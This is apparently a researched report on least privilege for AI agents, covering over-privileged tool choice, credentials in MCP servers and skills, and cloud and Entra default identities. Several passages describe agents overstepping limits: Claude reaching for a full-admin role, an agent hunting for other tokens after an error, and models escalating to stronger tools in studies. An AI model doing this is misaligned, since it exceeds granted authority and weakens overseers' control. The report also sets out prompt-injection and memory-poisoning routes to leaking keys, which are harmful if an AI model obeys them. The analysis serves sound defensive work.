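The automated check blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. It now also looks at whether a pull request would go to a public repository, the step that exposed the data in the demonstration. But in tests reported in March, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user asked. The sample was small, and Anthropic has since strengthened the check.

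### Agents that choose the stronger tool

An agent can use more authority than it needs even without an attacker. In one case at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked the attempt.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu et al., 2026) measured how often this happens in 544 scenarios, and 6 of the 11 models tested chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time. Each scenario gave the agent a task and six simulated tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones, any of which could do the task alone. The first call to each lower-privilege tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a violation if the agent used a higher-privilege tool within five turns and before trying all three lower-privilege ones.

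Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did this in 64.9% of scenarios, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It lowered the rate from 68.8% to 62.5% for one model but raised it from 50.4% to 60.7% for another. Such training doesn't necessarily teach a model to use less authority when it carries out legitimate requests.

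The temporary errors account for much of the effect. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool first in only 5 scenarios, after one lower-privilege tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35. A follow-up study, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026), also ran the scenarios without errors on three small models. In those runs, Qwen3-8B used a higher-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios, compared with 56.6% in the study's runs with errors. The 30% figure therefore describes agents whose tools are failing, and is probably too high for ordinary work.

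The exact rates also differ between the two studies. The follow-up ranked five larger models in the same order as the original, but found a rate of 12.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with the 55.9% Yang and colleagues had found. Both studies used simulated tools, and neither included the newest models.

The follow-up's main experiment labeled each tool's description with its privilege level and a cost from 1 to 10. This cut early use of the stronger tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, though, the agent tried each weaker tool once and then moved to a stronger one, when a second call to any weaker tool would have worked. The labels worked better when combined with an instruction to prefer least privilege. With both, Qwen3.5-397B finished 51.1% of scenarios without a higher-privilege tool, up from 18.8%. That is a useful gain from a few words of text, but nearly half the scenarios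 were still either unfinished or finished with more authority than necessary.

When a tool fails, an agent with a broad token can turn to more powerful ones, whatever its instructions say. GitHub would refuse those calls if the token didn't cover them, which is another reason to narrow the token itself.

### Where agents' credentials are kept

A narrow token helps only if the agent can't find a broader one. In one incident from Anthropic's log, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching for other tokens in environment variables and configuration files, where they are commonly kept. In the instructions for its MCP server, GitHub tells users to grant only the necessary permissions and to store the token in an environment variable. It also notes that some applications require the token to be written directly into a configuration file.

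Since a March 2025 revision, MCP has supported OAuth, a better method that can give a server short-lived credentials with a limited scope. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many services people want to connect don't support OAuth, so many servers use an ordinary API key instead.

Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, tried to measure how common this is. The study used a language model to classify the README files, which explain how to install and use a program, of 5,205 repositories found through GitHub's search. About 88% of servers mentioned credentials, about 53% relied on static API keys or access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Among servers that used API keys, 79% read the key from an environment variable.

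GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, and Skverer sorted them by popularity, so the sample overrepresents well-known servers. About 30% of the repositories contained no real server, which leaves fewer than 4,000. The language model also couldn't identify the credential type for 26.4% of servers, and Skverer suspects that some of those need no credential at all. Still, the main comparison would hold even if all the unknown servers used OAuth, because OAuth's share would then be about 35%, well below 53%. Skverer's employer, Astrix, sells credential security products.

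The study provides little information about how much access these credentials give, because static keys and OAuth tokens can each have narrow or broad permissions. Skverer also tried to separate tools that read from tools that write, but the README files didn't contain enough information. So the 53% is evidence of long-lived secrets, and evidence of excess permissions has to come from other studies.

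Some of these secrets become public. Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a GitGuardian survey that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 (about 9%) were valid. Attackers don't always need a secret. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025) reports that the security company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 MCP servers on the public internet with no authorisation controls, which is a case of open invocation.

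Agents also get new abilities from skills, which are packages of written instructions and code that often run on the user's own machine. An installed skill can usually read the same environment variables and files as the agent. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a large marketplace. They searched the text and code for signs of credential handling, ran 3,156 suspicious skills in a sandbox with fake credentials, and manually reviewed the 1,427 that behaved suspiciously.

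They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, of which 83 were malicious and 437 were careless. Most of the careless leaks came from debug messages, which developers use to check values while writing code and then forget to remove. On an ordinary computer, a key printed to the screen may go no further. An agent's software feeds that output back to the model as part of its working text, and an attacker could plant an instruction asking for the key.

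This study is stronger than Skverer's because it uses a random sample, but it covers one marketplace and counts each skill once, however many people use it. The true rate is probably somewhat higher than 3.1%, because the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript in depth and each sandbox run ended after two minutes. At a 3.1% rate, a user who installed 20 skills at random would have about a 47% chance (1 − 0.969²⁰) of installing at least one that leaks credentials. Real users don't choose at random, and popular skills may be safer or more dangerous than average.

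Among the careless skills, 107 had credentials written directly into their files. After Chen and colleagues reported them, developers fixed 91.6% of these cases, but the credentials remained in more than 50 copies that other people had already made of the repositories. Deleting a credential from the original doesn't remove it from the copies, so the owner has to revoke it.

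## Default permissions on Google Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

The developer in the GitHub example chose a broad token for convenience. On a cloud platform, the provider may make that choice for the customer, because every agent must run under some identity and the setup process supplies one. Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, tested what these default identities could access on Google's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore.

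In both tests, the researchers began with an agent they controlled. The results therefore show what an attacker could do after a compromise, not how likely a compromise is. Palo Alto Networks sells products that detect these settings, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But the findings are mostly lists of permissions, which customers can check in their own accounts.

### One Google identity for a whole project

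Vertex AI is Google Cloud's platform for building and running AI systems, and its Agent Engine hosts agents that customers have written. (Google has renamed Vertex AI to Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and Agent Engine to Agent Runtime.) In Unit 42's *Double Agents*, researchers deployed an agent on Agent Engine with the default settings. The agent ran as a "service agent", a type of account that Google creates and manages so that its own services can use a customer's resources.

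Google creates one such account per product in each project, the unit in which a Google Cloud customer groups its resources. All the agents in a project that keep the default therefore act under the same identity. (Microsoft's Entra Agent ID shares credentials in another way, through a parent object.)

Software on a Google Cloud machine can ask a local service for a token, so developers don't have to store a password in their code. Unit 42's researchers gave their agent a tool that requested the token and returned it to them. The token let them list and read the contents of every storage bucket in the customer's project. The storage permissions Unit 42 lists allow reading but not writing or deleting.

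An agent that answers questions about holiday policy might need only one bucket, but in a project with 30 buckets it could also read the other 29, perhaps including backups and payroll files. Any working password in those files would extend the blast radius to whatever that password unlocks, as the stored secret did in the earlier bucket example.

An attacker who could only plant text for an ordinary agent to read would have a harder time getting the token, because the agent would need a tool that can run code or send arbitrary requests from its machine. Unit 42 suggests that an attacker could instead publish a useful-looking agent with a malicious tool inside, since developers often deploy agents that other people have built.

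The same credentials gave access to private repositories of Google's container images, which package a program with the files it needs to run. These images contained the core of the service that runs customers' agents. Ordinary user accounts couldn't open the repositories, so the access came specifically from the service agent. The researchers could also see the names of restricted images they hadn't known about. In the Google-managed project that hosted their agent, they found a deployment file that named a restricted Google bucket, but they couldn't open the bucket.

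Reading the images exposes Google's code and could help an attacker look for flaws in it. Changing them would be far worse, because an altered image could compromise other customers' agents. Google confirmed to Unit 42 that its controls prevent the service agent from altering production images.

### Workspace scopes without permissions

The token's scopes also covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, which are part of Google Workspace. It would be easy to conclude that the agent could read the company's email, but by default it couldn't. A request has to pass two checks: the token's scopes must include the service, and the account must have permission for the operation. In set notation,

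usable access = permissions ∩ scopes.

By default, the service agent had no permissions for Workspace, so the broad scopes did not increase the damage an attacker could do with it. Unit 42 calls this lack of permissions an effective security boundary but still objects to the scopes, which customers could not edit. The bucket access was already dangerous, but the scopes would matter only if an administrator later made the mistake of giving the service agent a Workspace permission. The scope check would not then restrict the agent's use of that permission.

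### How someone with little access could take over the account

*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) examines how an attacker might get control of one of these accounts, a step that Unit 42's test skipped. Shparaga and Hasson work for XM Cyber, which sells software for finding attack paths. They found two ways for a user with limited permissions to obtain the credentials of a more powerful service agent.

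One attack begins with permission to update an existing agent on Agent Engine. The researchers replaced an agent's currency-conversion tool with a version containing malicious code, which ran the next time someone used the tool. This gave them the default service agent's token, which they could use to access chat sessions, agents' memories and the storage buckets. The person making the update didn't need any storage permissions in the project.

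The other involves Ray, a software library for scaling up AI workloads, which Google offers as a managed service on Vertex AI. A user with the read-only "Vertex AI Viewer" role could open a session with full administrator control on the main machine of a Ray cluster. From there, they could get the token of another Google-managed account, which could read and write the company's storage buckets and its data in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

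The account in the Ray case also had permission to create tokens for other service accounts, which could have given an attacker access to many more identities. Shparaga and Hasson found that these operations failed because the token's scopes didn't cover them. In the Workspace case, the token had broad scopes but was limited by missing permissions. An administrator who checks only scopes or only permissions can therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger.

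Google replied that the services were "working as intended" but passed the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. The defaults were still in place when XM Cyber published its findings in January 2026.

Google's answer is fairly reasonable for the Agent Engine finding, because on any platform a person who can rewrite an agent's code can use the agent's authority. Customers can restrict who holds the update permission, as Shparaga and Hasson advise, but may not realise that it indirectly lets its holder read every bucket in the project.

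The answer is much less convincing for Ray, because an administrator who gives someone a role called "Viewer" has no reason to expect that person to get full control of a machine. Shparaga and Hasson recommend checking who has the role and limiting the relevant permissions to people who need computing access. That would work, but only if customers know that the role's name is misleading.

### AgentCore's wildcard role

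Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a service for running agents on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform. AWS offered a starter toolkit, a command-line program that set up an agent's runtime, memory store and image repository. The toolkit also created an execution role, which determines what the agent can do in the customer's AWS account.

Unit 42 found that this role used wildcards. An AWS permission allows an operation on specified resources, and an asterisk in place of a resource's name means all of them. The toolkit used wildcards for memories, code interpreters, container images and other agents, so each agent could reach those belonging to every other agent in the account. Unit 42 named the problem "Agent God Mode".

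Suppose a company runs 20 agents in one AWS account, each with its own memory, image and code interpreter, and an attacker takes over one agent. The table shows how many resources that agent's role would cover.

| Permission | Wildcard role | Scoped role | What the attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and write memories | 20 | 1 | Past conversations, and a way to plant false information |
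| Download container images | 20, plus images of unrelated software | 1 | Code and configuration files |
| Run code interpreters | 20 | 1 | The permissions of each interpreter |
| Call other agents | 19 | 0 | Indirect use of those agents' tools and data |

A code interpreter is a sandbox in which an agent runs code it has written. Each interpreter has its own role, separate from the agent's, so an attacker who compromises an agent can gain permissions by running code in an interpreter that has more access than the agent. This works only if the account contains such an interpreter.

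Permission to call other agents creates another confused deputy. An agent that handles public questions could send instructions to one that manages payments, and the payments agent would act on them with its own permissions. Restricting memory access may also not be enough, because an attacker who can no longer read another agent's memory might still be able to call that agent and ask what it remembers.

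### From an image to another agent's memory

To read another agent's memory, an attacker needed both the memory permission and the memory's identifier, which contained a hard-to-guess string of characters. Unit 42 used the permission to download images to get another agent's image, and found the identifier in a file inside it. With the identifier, an attacker could read that agent's past conversations or add false ones.

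As with the GitHub token, the danger comes from combining image access with memory access. On its own, image access seems to expose only code, and memory access seems to require an identifier that the attacker doesn't have.

Keeping identifiers out of images would block this route, but identifiers are weak protection because developers don't usually treat them as secrets. Limiting the role to the agent's own memory is safer, because knowing another identifier would then be useless.

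Wildcards also make each agent's security depend on all the others. Suppose each of the 20 agents has a 1% chance of compromise over some period, independently of the rest. With properly scoped roles, an attacker can read a particular memory only by compromising the agent it belongs to, so the chance of exposure is 1%. With the wildcard role, compromising any of the 20 is enough, and the chance becomes

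1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

The expected number of exposed memories rises from 0.2 to about 3.6. If the company doubles its fleet to 40 agents, each memory's chance of exposure rises to about 33%, even if the new agents are unrelated to the old ones. Each memory's chance of exposure is also at least as high as the most vulnerable agent's chance of compromise. If a public help-desk agent has a 10% chance of compromise, every other agent's memory in the account has at least a 10% chance of exposure.

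The 1% is invented, and these figures assume that a successful attacker uses all the access available and that all the agents share one AWS account. The wildcard permissions that Unit 42 describes cover only one account, so a company could reduce the risk by putting its most sensitive agents in a separate account.

In *AgentCore or AgentSore*, Torkura (2026) reproduced the attack with two test agents in the same account. Torkura co-founded Mitigant, which sells simulated attacks for testing cloud security. Unit 42 had demonstrated the problem with images and memories. Torkura's test used all four permissions, and the attack itself took less than a minute.

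In that test, a single request returned the other agent's conversation history, including working credentials and customer conversations. Mitigant had set up both agents, so the test doesn't show what companies' agents usually store. But the support tickets in the Drift case contained passwords and keys that people had pasted into them, and there is little reason to expect conversations with agents to contain fewer of them.

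Torkura also planted an instruction in the other agent's memory, where it persisted into later sessions. Revoking the attacker's access would not remove the instruction, so a company that found such an attack would have to clean up the memory as well as fix the role.

The attack could be hard to find because, by default, AWS's activity log does not record reads from or writes to an agent's memory, code interpreter runs, or calls to other agents. Customers can turn on this logging, but the log hides the text added to a memory. An investigator might therefore be able to prove that one agent wrote to another's memory but be unable to tell from the log what it wrote.

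### What Google and AWS advised

Google advised customers to replace the default service agent with a custom service account, an option it calls "Bring Your Own Service Account". The customer creates the account and gives it only the permissions the agent needs. The holiday-policy agent could then read its one bucket but not the other 29. Google also revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses.

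A custom service account limits the damage only if someone configures it carefully. Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* explains that an agent can access everything its service account can access. If several agents share one custom account, compromising any of them would therefore expose all of that access. *Vertex AI access control with IAM* also warns that Google's predefined roles often include more permissions than a customer needs, and it recommends custom roles instead.

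Unit 42 reported the AgentCore problem to AWS on 17 November 2025, and AWS gave its conclusions on 28 January 2026. AWS agreed that the generated roles did not follow least privilege and said they "should never be used in a production system". It advised customers to write a custom role for each production agent. It also added a warning to its documentation that the default roles were for development and testing.

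That statement is clear, but it came after customers had begun using a tool that made the broad role the easiest choice. The toolkit's guide, AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, advertises "Instant Setup" as the benefit of automatic role creation. Further down, it tells customers to limit access to specific models and images when they move to production. A developer whose agent already works could easily miss that step.

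The guide also doesn't reliably describe the role that Unit 42 examined. Its sample policy lets an agent download every image in the account but omits the wildcards for memories, code interpreters and other agents. Customers should therefore check the role in their own account to see what an existing agent can do.

### What new AWS deployments receive

AWS now recommends a different program, the AgentCore CLI, for new projects. Kashinath (2026) writes in *docs*, a permissions guide for the program, that the roles the program creates have policies "scoped to the specific resource". If the program follows this description, a new agent no longer gets access to every other agent's memory by default. However, the roles have no permission boundary, a separate upper limit on what a role can do, so someone could later widen an agent's role without running into that limit.

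AWS's documentation was inconsistent on this point. In June 2026, *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* warned that policies created by the new program gave broad access and were unsuitable for production. The policy printed below the warning was the one developers had needed to run the old toolkit, so the warning was probably a leftover. By December, AWS had replaced it with a narrower warning about the permissions used to deploy agents.

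Those deployment permissions are now the broadest part of the default setup. The new program uses CloudFormation, an AWS service that builds infrastructure from a template. Kashinath explains that CloudFormation uses a separate role that has full administrator rights over the account by default. Only CloudFormation can use this role directly, so an attacker who takes over a deployed agent doesn't automatically get it.

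Developers don't hold those administrator rights either, but they can start a deployment, and CloudFormation can then create any resource defined in the template. An attacker with a developer's credentials, or a coding agent running with them, could probably use this to create a much more powerful identity. This is similar to controlling an issuer, as described earlier.

AWS recommends custom deployment policies for production, and Kashinath provides a narrower one that companies can use instead of full administrator rights. AWS also points out that no single policy can provide least privilege for every project, because projects use different resources.

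AWS publishes a sample execution role for customers who prefer to write their own. As of December 2026, the sample still lets the agent download every container image the account stores in the agent's region. It doesn't include access to memories, code interpreters or other agents, so an identifier found in an image would not give the agent access to another agent's memory. Any passwords left in the images would still be exposed.

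The sample also lets an agent get an access token by supplying a user's identifier, without proof from the company's login system that the user has signed in. On the same page, AWS recommends denying this operation in production when an application can supply that proof. A customer who copies the sample without reading the surrounding text would leave the operation allowed.

AWS's *Migrating from the Bedrock AgentCore Starter Toolkit to the AgentCore CLI* explains that an imported agent keeps its original execution role, which the new program won't manage or change. This avoids breaking an agent already in use, but it also means that a company can move to the recommended tool and keep every wildcard permission in the old role. The old toolkit gave its roles names with a recognisable prefix, so an administrator or a permission scanner can search for them.

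### What new Google deployments receive

Google now offers Agent Identity, which gives each agent its own identity and is a better alternative to both the default service agent and a custom service account. Google Cloud announced in *What's new in IAM* that it is generally available for agents on Agent Runtime. By default, the agent can use models and access its own logs, metrics, sessions, memories and sandboxes, according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*. The list does not include storage buckets, so the customer has to grant access to any that the agent needs.

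Google also ties the agent's tokens to the environment where the agent runs, much like the key-bound tokens that Okta recommends. This would have stopped Unit 42 from using the token on another machine, but a malicious tool inside the agent could presumably still make requests from the approved environment. The narrow default permissions therefore matter more against an attacker who already controls the agent. Customers can turn off the token restriction for special cases, though Google strongly discourages it.

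Google Cloud's *Agent Identity* adds that agents do not share these identities by default and that developers cannot create long-lived keys for them. If a company deletes an agent and deploys a replacement, the new agent gets a new identity and doesn't inherit the old one's permissions. This prevents access from building up with each replacement, but someone has to grant the new agent the permissions it needs.

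The main weakness is that customers have to choose Agent Identity when they create an agent. Otherwise, Google uses a custom service account if the customer has specified one, or the project's default service agent if not, according to Google Cloud's *vertexai.genai.types.IdentityType*, a technical reference last updated in May 2026. Unit 42 took over a service agent of this default type, and neither Google's reply to Unit 42 nor its guide to managing access mentions removing the service agent's access to storage.

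Two agents on the same platform can therefore have very different blast radii, depending on one setting.

| How the customer deploys the agent | Identity | Default reach |
|---|---|---|
| Google, no identity chosen | Service agent shared across the project | Every storage bucket in the project, in Unit 42's test |
| Google, custom service account | Account chosen by the customer | Whatever the customer grants |
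| Google, Agent Identity | One per agent | The agent's own sessions, memories and logs, plus models |
| AWS, old starter toolkit | Generated role | Memories, interpreters, images and agents across the account |
| AWS, new agent with AgentCore CLI | Generated role | The specific resource, according to Kashinath |
| AWS, agent imported from the old toolkit | Original role | Unchanged |

### Who should be responsible for the defaults?

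Cloud providers have good reasons to make setup easy. A developer trying out a platform wants an agent that works the first time, and the provider can't know which data the agent will need. If the default permissions are too narrow, the developer gets an error and may attach an even broader role, much as the team in Microsoft's example did. Customers also know much more than the provider about which of their data is sensitive.

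This argument is strongest for customer data. Google can't guess which of 30 buckets an agent should read, so someone at the company has to decide. But giving the agent no access until then would be safer than letting it read them all. The developer would have to name a bucket, and reviewers could see that choice in the permission. With the broad default, the agent can read payroll files even though nobody decided that it should.

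The argument is weak for resources that belong to the agent itself. The AWS toolkit created the agent's memory and image repository, so it could have limited the role to them. The newer AgentCore CLI limits its roles this way, and Google's Agent Identity restricts agents to their own memories and sessions by default. In these cases, the provider can narrow access without extra work from the developer.

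AWS customers could replace the toolkit's role, and Google customers could use a custom service account, so both share some of the responsibility for keeping the defaults in production. But only Google could correct the Workspace scopes and the permissions on its private image repositories.

A warning in the documentation helps customers who read it before they deploy, but there is no good evidence on how many do. Unit 42, XM Cyber and Mitigant don't report how many production agents use these defaults, or describe a real attack that exploited them, so the harm so far may be small. The case for safer defaults rests on how much an attacker could reach and how little effort it would take to prevent that. On AWS, the effort seems to be small.

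A provider could still offer a broad role for prototypes and make it expire after a few weeks. A prototype that had become part of the business would then stop working until someone gave it a proper role. That would be inconvenient, but it would also cut off access for forgotten prototypes, like the one whose unretired credential let attackers into Klue.

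## One credential for many agents in Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft Entra Agent ID, like Google's Agent Identity, gives each agent its own identity, but all the agents built from one template depend on the same credential. Anyone who gets hold of that credential can act as every agent built from the template, sometimes in several tenants at once. A tenant is one organisation's directory in Entra, where Microsoft's business customers keep accounts for their staff and software.

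### The four objects

Microsoft adapted the design from its older system for ordinary applications. In that system, a developer registers an application once, in a home tenant. Every tenant that uses the application then gets a service principal, which is the application's account in that tenant.

The agent version has four kinds of object, which Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), a three-part series, describes in detail:

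- A **blueprint** is the template for one kind of agent. It corresponds to the application's registration and holds the credential.
- A **blueprint principal** represents the blueprint in one tenant, where it creates and manages agents.
- An **agent identity** is the account that an individual agent uses. It is a type of service principal with its own permissions, and one blueprint can have many of them in each tenant.
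- An **agent user** is an optional user account that belongs to one agent identity. An agent needs it for things that only a user account can have, such as a mailbox.

### How one credential obtains every agent's tokens

Microsoft describes agent identities as having no credentials of their own. For example, when an agent needs to read a calendar, the service that runs the agent presents the blueprint's credential to Entra and specifies which agent identity to act as. Entra returns an intermediate token, which the service can use only to request another token. The service presents the intermediate token as proof, and Entra issues an access token for the calendar in the agent's name. Acting as an agent user requires another exchange.

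The credential and the permissions are therefore attached to different objects, as Compass Security, a security-testing company, pointed out in 2026 after two weeks of tests. The blueprint principal's own token allowed it only to manage agents, so a reviewer who looked at that token alone would miss most of the blueprint's effective authority, which includes everything its agents can do.

Short-lived tokens don't stop an attacker who has the blueprint secret, because the attacker can keep requesting new ones. In one of Compass Security's tests, a token for an agent identity expired after about ten minutes, but the blueprint secret used to obtain it was valid for a year.

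An agent's access token doesn't let it act as the other agents, which limits an attacker who only misleads one agent with planted text. The danger is greater if the attacker takes over the service that requests the tokens, because that service must be able to use the blueprint's credential.

### Counting the identities

According to Datadog Security Labs, a blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities per tenant, each with one optional agent user. With *t* tenants, *n* agent identities in each and *u* agent users in each, the blueprint's credential covers

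t × (1 + n + u)

identities, where the 1 is the blueprint principal. For a blueprint used in three tenants, the total is

3 × (1 + 250 + 250) = 1,503.

A classic application used in three tenants would have three service principals.

The figure of 1,503 can be exceeded. According to Microsoft's documentation, the cap of 250 applies only to outside platforms that create agents without a signed-in user. Microsoft's own platforms, Foundry and Copilot Studio, are exempt, and so are requests made on behalf of a user. During the preview, Microsoft also invited customers who needed more to contact its representatives.

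Most blueprints are probably much smaller, but large fleets exist. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* reports that just over half of the tenants the security company examined used agent identities, and almost half of those had more than 100. It doesn't give the number of agent identities per blueprint.

The harm depends on what the identities can do. If 250 agents can read only the canteen menu, an attacker with their blueprint's credential can read nothing else. If the company then uses the same blueprint for one more agent, which can reset passwords, the attacker can reset passwords too, and the credential becomes one of the most dangerous in the company. An attacker could also combine the permissions of different agents to leak private data. In the GitHub demonstration, a single agent's permissions were enough to do this.

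### Permissions that agents inherit

An administrator can grant permissions to each agent identity separately or let agents inherit them. Compass Security found that inheritance has two conditions: the blueprint must allow the permission to pass down, and an administrator must have granted it to the blueprint principal in that tenant. An agent's permissions are therefore

direct ∪ (allowed by the blueprint ∩ granted to the blueprint principal).

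Suppose 40 agents share a blueprint and 30 of them need to read the staff directory. The administrator can grant that permission once instead of 30 times, but the other ten agents also get it, as does any agent later created from the blueprint.

Microsoft recommends starting with a short list of essential permissions. It limits each blueprint to ten services with inheritable permissions and 40 listed permissions per service, which still allows 400 in total. A blueprint can also let agents inherit every permission for a given service.

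Inherited permissions don't appear on the agent identity. To find them, an administrator has to compare the blueprint's settings with the permissions granted to the blueprint principal. Someone who opens an agent's record and sees no grants could easily conclude that the agent has no access.

Compass Security also found that a blueprint principal could always create new agents, even when the portal didn't show that permission. Its testers used this to demonstrate a form of phishing. An administrator in one tenant approved a blueprint that the testers controlled from another. The testers then created an agent in the first tenant, and it inherited the approved permissions. Deleting a suspicious agent is therefore not enough, because an attacker who still has the blueprint's credential can create another.

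Datadog Security Labs describes inheritance as a way to pass down delegated permissions, which limit an agent to what a signed-in user could do. But in Compass Security's phishing test, the agent inherited an application permission, which works without a user and often covers a whole tenant. Administrators shouldn't assume that inherited access is limited to one person's data.

### Powerful roles that agents can still hold

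According to its documentation, Microsoft prevents agents from holding some of the most powerful roles, including Global Administrator, which controls the whole tenant, Privileged Role Administrator, and User Administrator. Agents may still hold several roles with broad access, although the documentation describes the permitted roles as "lower privileged". For example, Exchange Administrator manages the company's email system, SharePoint Administrator manages its shared files, and Global Reader gives a wide view of the tenant's settings.

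AI Administrator is also on the permitted list. In Compass Security's tests, that role could add credentials to blueprints. If the role works the same way when an agent holds it, an attacker who compromised that agent could add a credential to any other blueprint in the tenant and act as all of that blueprint's agents.

Microsoft's June 2026 documentation didn't allow agents to hold custom roles, which customers define themselves. A later revision does, according to EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which tracks changes to the documentation. The list of permitted built-in roles therefore no longer covers every role an agent might have.

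Microsoft separately blocks some permissions for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software reads and changes data in Microsoft's cloud services. Compass Security tried to give an agent 1,041 permissions across Graph and 78 other services, and Entra blocked 97 of them. Many permissions are harmless, but the 944 that Entra allowed included six Graph permissions that Compass Security classes as dangerous. Some of these six had much the same effect as permissions that Entra blocked.

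| Blocked for agents | What researchers could still grant in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| The Global Administrator role | A permission to assign roles, including Global Administrator |
| Permission to manage every application | Permission to update applications, including adding credentials to them |
| Permission to manage every user's sign-in methods | Permission to issue a temporary sign-in pass for any user |

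Compass Security tested the first of these. The testers started from a blueprint owner's account, added a credential to the blueprint, and acted as its agent to make the owner's account a Global Administrator, though the agent never held the forbidden role.

The blocks on Entra roles and Graph permissions also don't cover everything an agent can access. Compass Security found no restrictions on the roles agents could hold in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, where an agent could be the owner of a company's servers and databases. The blocks are a useful safety net, but a company can't rely on them to keep its agents to least privilege.

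### From one tenant into another

Datadog Security Labs showed how an attack can spread from one tenant to another through a blueprint. In its scenario, a parent company and its subsidiary had separate tenants. The parent made a blueprint for personnel agents, and the subsidiary used it to create an agent that helped staff who were locked out of their accounts. This agent could look up users and issue temporary passes, which let someone sign in without a password or a second proof of identity.

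The attacker began with the account of an Agent ID Administrator in the parent's tenant and added a new credential to the blueprint. The blueprint had no agents to take over in that tenant, but the attacker learned of the subsidiary from a guest account, and the new credential also worked in the subsidiary's tenant. The attacker used it to act as the subsidiary's agent, issued an eight-hour pass for a Global Administrator and signed in with full control of the subsidiary's tenant.

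The blueprint covered only three identities: a blueprint principal in each of the two tenants and the one agent. That is as many as the classic application had in the earlier calculation, and far fewer than 1,503. The attack succeeded because the agent could issue a pass for any user, including directory administrators, even though an agent that helps locked-out staff has little reason to sign in as an administrator.

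Datadog Security Labs acknowledges that a classic application with the same permission would have exposed the subsidiary in the same way. It compares the attack to one by Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group that also used an application from one tenant to gain privileges in another. The agent model adds to this risk because one blueprint can cover more identities with more varied permissions.

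The demonstration helps show who can prevent the damage after an attacker gets this far, but not how often attackers do, since it began with a stolen administrator account. The subsidiary's administrators had approved the agent, but they couldn't see or remove the blueprint's credentials, which only the parent's tenant could manage. They depended on the parent's security however carefully they restricted their own administrator roles.

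If the subsidiary had created its own blueprint, an attacker in the parent's tenant would have had no credential that worked in the subsidiary's. Datadog Security Labs recommends that customers create their own blueprint wherever a supplier's agent allows it. If an agent must use an outside blueprint, Datadog advises customers to treat each permission as if they were granting it to the supplier's tenant.

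### The flaw Silverfort found

Until April 2026, the Agent ID Administrator role also gave access to accounts unrelated to agents, although Microsoft documented it as limited to agent objects. Silverfort found that someone with the role could become the owner of any application's service principal in the tenant, add a credential and sign in as that application.

According to Silverfort, this happened because some agent identities are implemented as service principals. The role needed permission to change the owners of agent identities, and Entra apparently didn't check whether a service principal belonged to an agent. The same technique failed on application registrations, which fits this explanation.

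In its demonstration, Silverfort used the Agent ID Administrator role to take over an application with the Global Administrator role. About 99% of the tenants it examined had at least one privileged service principal, so an attacker would usually have had a valuable target. Few of those tenants used the Agent ID Administrator role yet, which limited the practical risk. Silverfort didn't report any attack that exploited the flaw.

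Silverfort reported the problem on 1 March, and Microsoft had fixed it in all its clouds by 9 April. Attempts to use this role to take ownership of a non-agent service principal now fail with a "Forbidden" error, according to The Hacker News (2026).

This was a product flaw. A customer who gave the role to someone responsible for agents had followed the documentation and could have avoided the flaw only by not assigning the role. But putting unrelated agents under one blueprint is the customer's design choice, which Microsoft can't fix with a patch.

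The fix also didn't change the Agent ID Administrator role's intended powers, which include adding credentials to blueprints. The attacker in Datadog Security Labs' demonstration used the same role in May, a month after the fix, according to the dates shown. Companies should therefore protect these accounts as carefully as those of their other senior administrators, although Silverfort noticed that Entra's interface didn't mark the role as privileged.

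### What the model improves

Entra Agent ID is better in several respects than what companies would otherwise use to run their agents, such as ordinary applications or borrowed staff accounts.

Agents have their own object type, so an administrator can list them without guessing which of a company's thousands of applications contain a language model. Microsoft also requires each agent identity to have a sponsor, a person or group responsible for its purpose. This partly solves the missing-owner problem, though a person listed as a sponsor may have left the company or forgotten the agent. Microsoft acknowledges in its FAQ that audit logs don't distinguish agents from other identities by default, so an investigator has to look up each account.

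The rule against adding credentials to agent identities helps defenders by giving them one place to check for credentials instead of as many as 250. With a classic application, an attacker can sometimes hide an extra credential on the service principal in one tenant, where the application's developer won't see it.

Fewer administrators can take over agents, too. In Compass Security's tests, the Application Administrator and Cloud Application Administrator roles could not control agent objects, although they can manage ordinary applications. The barred roles and permissions add some protection against careless grants, despite the gaps described above.

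Microsoft is also developing a way to retire forgotten agents. EntraDiff describes a policy, still in preview, that warns an agent's owner after 60 days without activity, disables the agent's identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. The policy would catch many abandoned prototypes, but an administrator has to turn it on.

### When to use separate blueprints

Microsoft advises customers to use one blueprint for each trust boundary, which it defines as a group of agents that one could assume an attacker would compromise together. Agents that share a runtime, stored secrets, files and a network belong in one group. In Microsoft's example, a retailer has three agents, which handle stock, product comparison and suppliers. The same team built all three, and they run in the same environment, so they can share a blueprint but should have separate identities and permissions. Agents that other teams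 run on other platforms should have their own blueprints.

This is sensible advice. If two agents run on one machine that stores both of their credentials, an attacker who takes over the machine gets both, so a second blueprint adds work but little protection.

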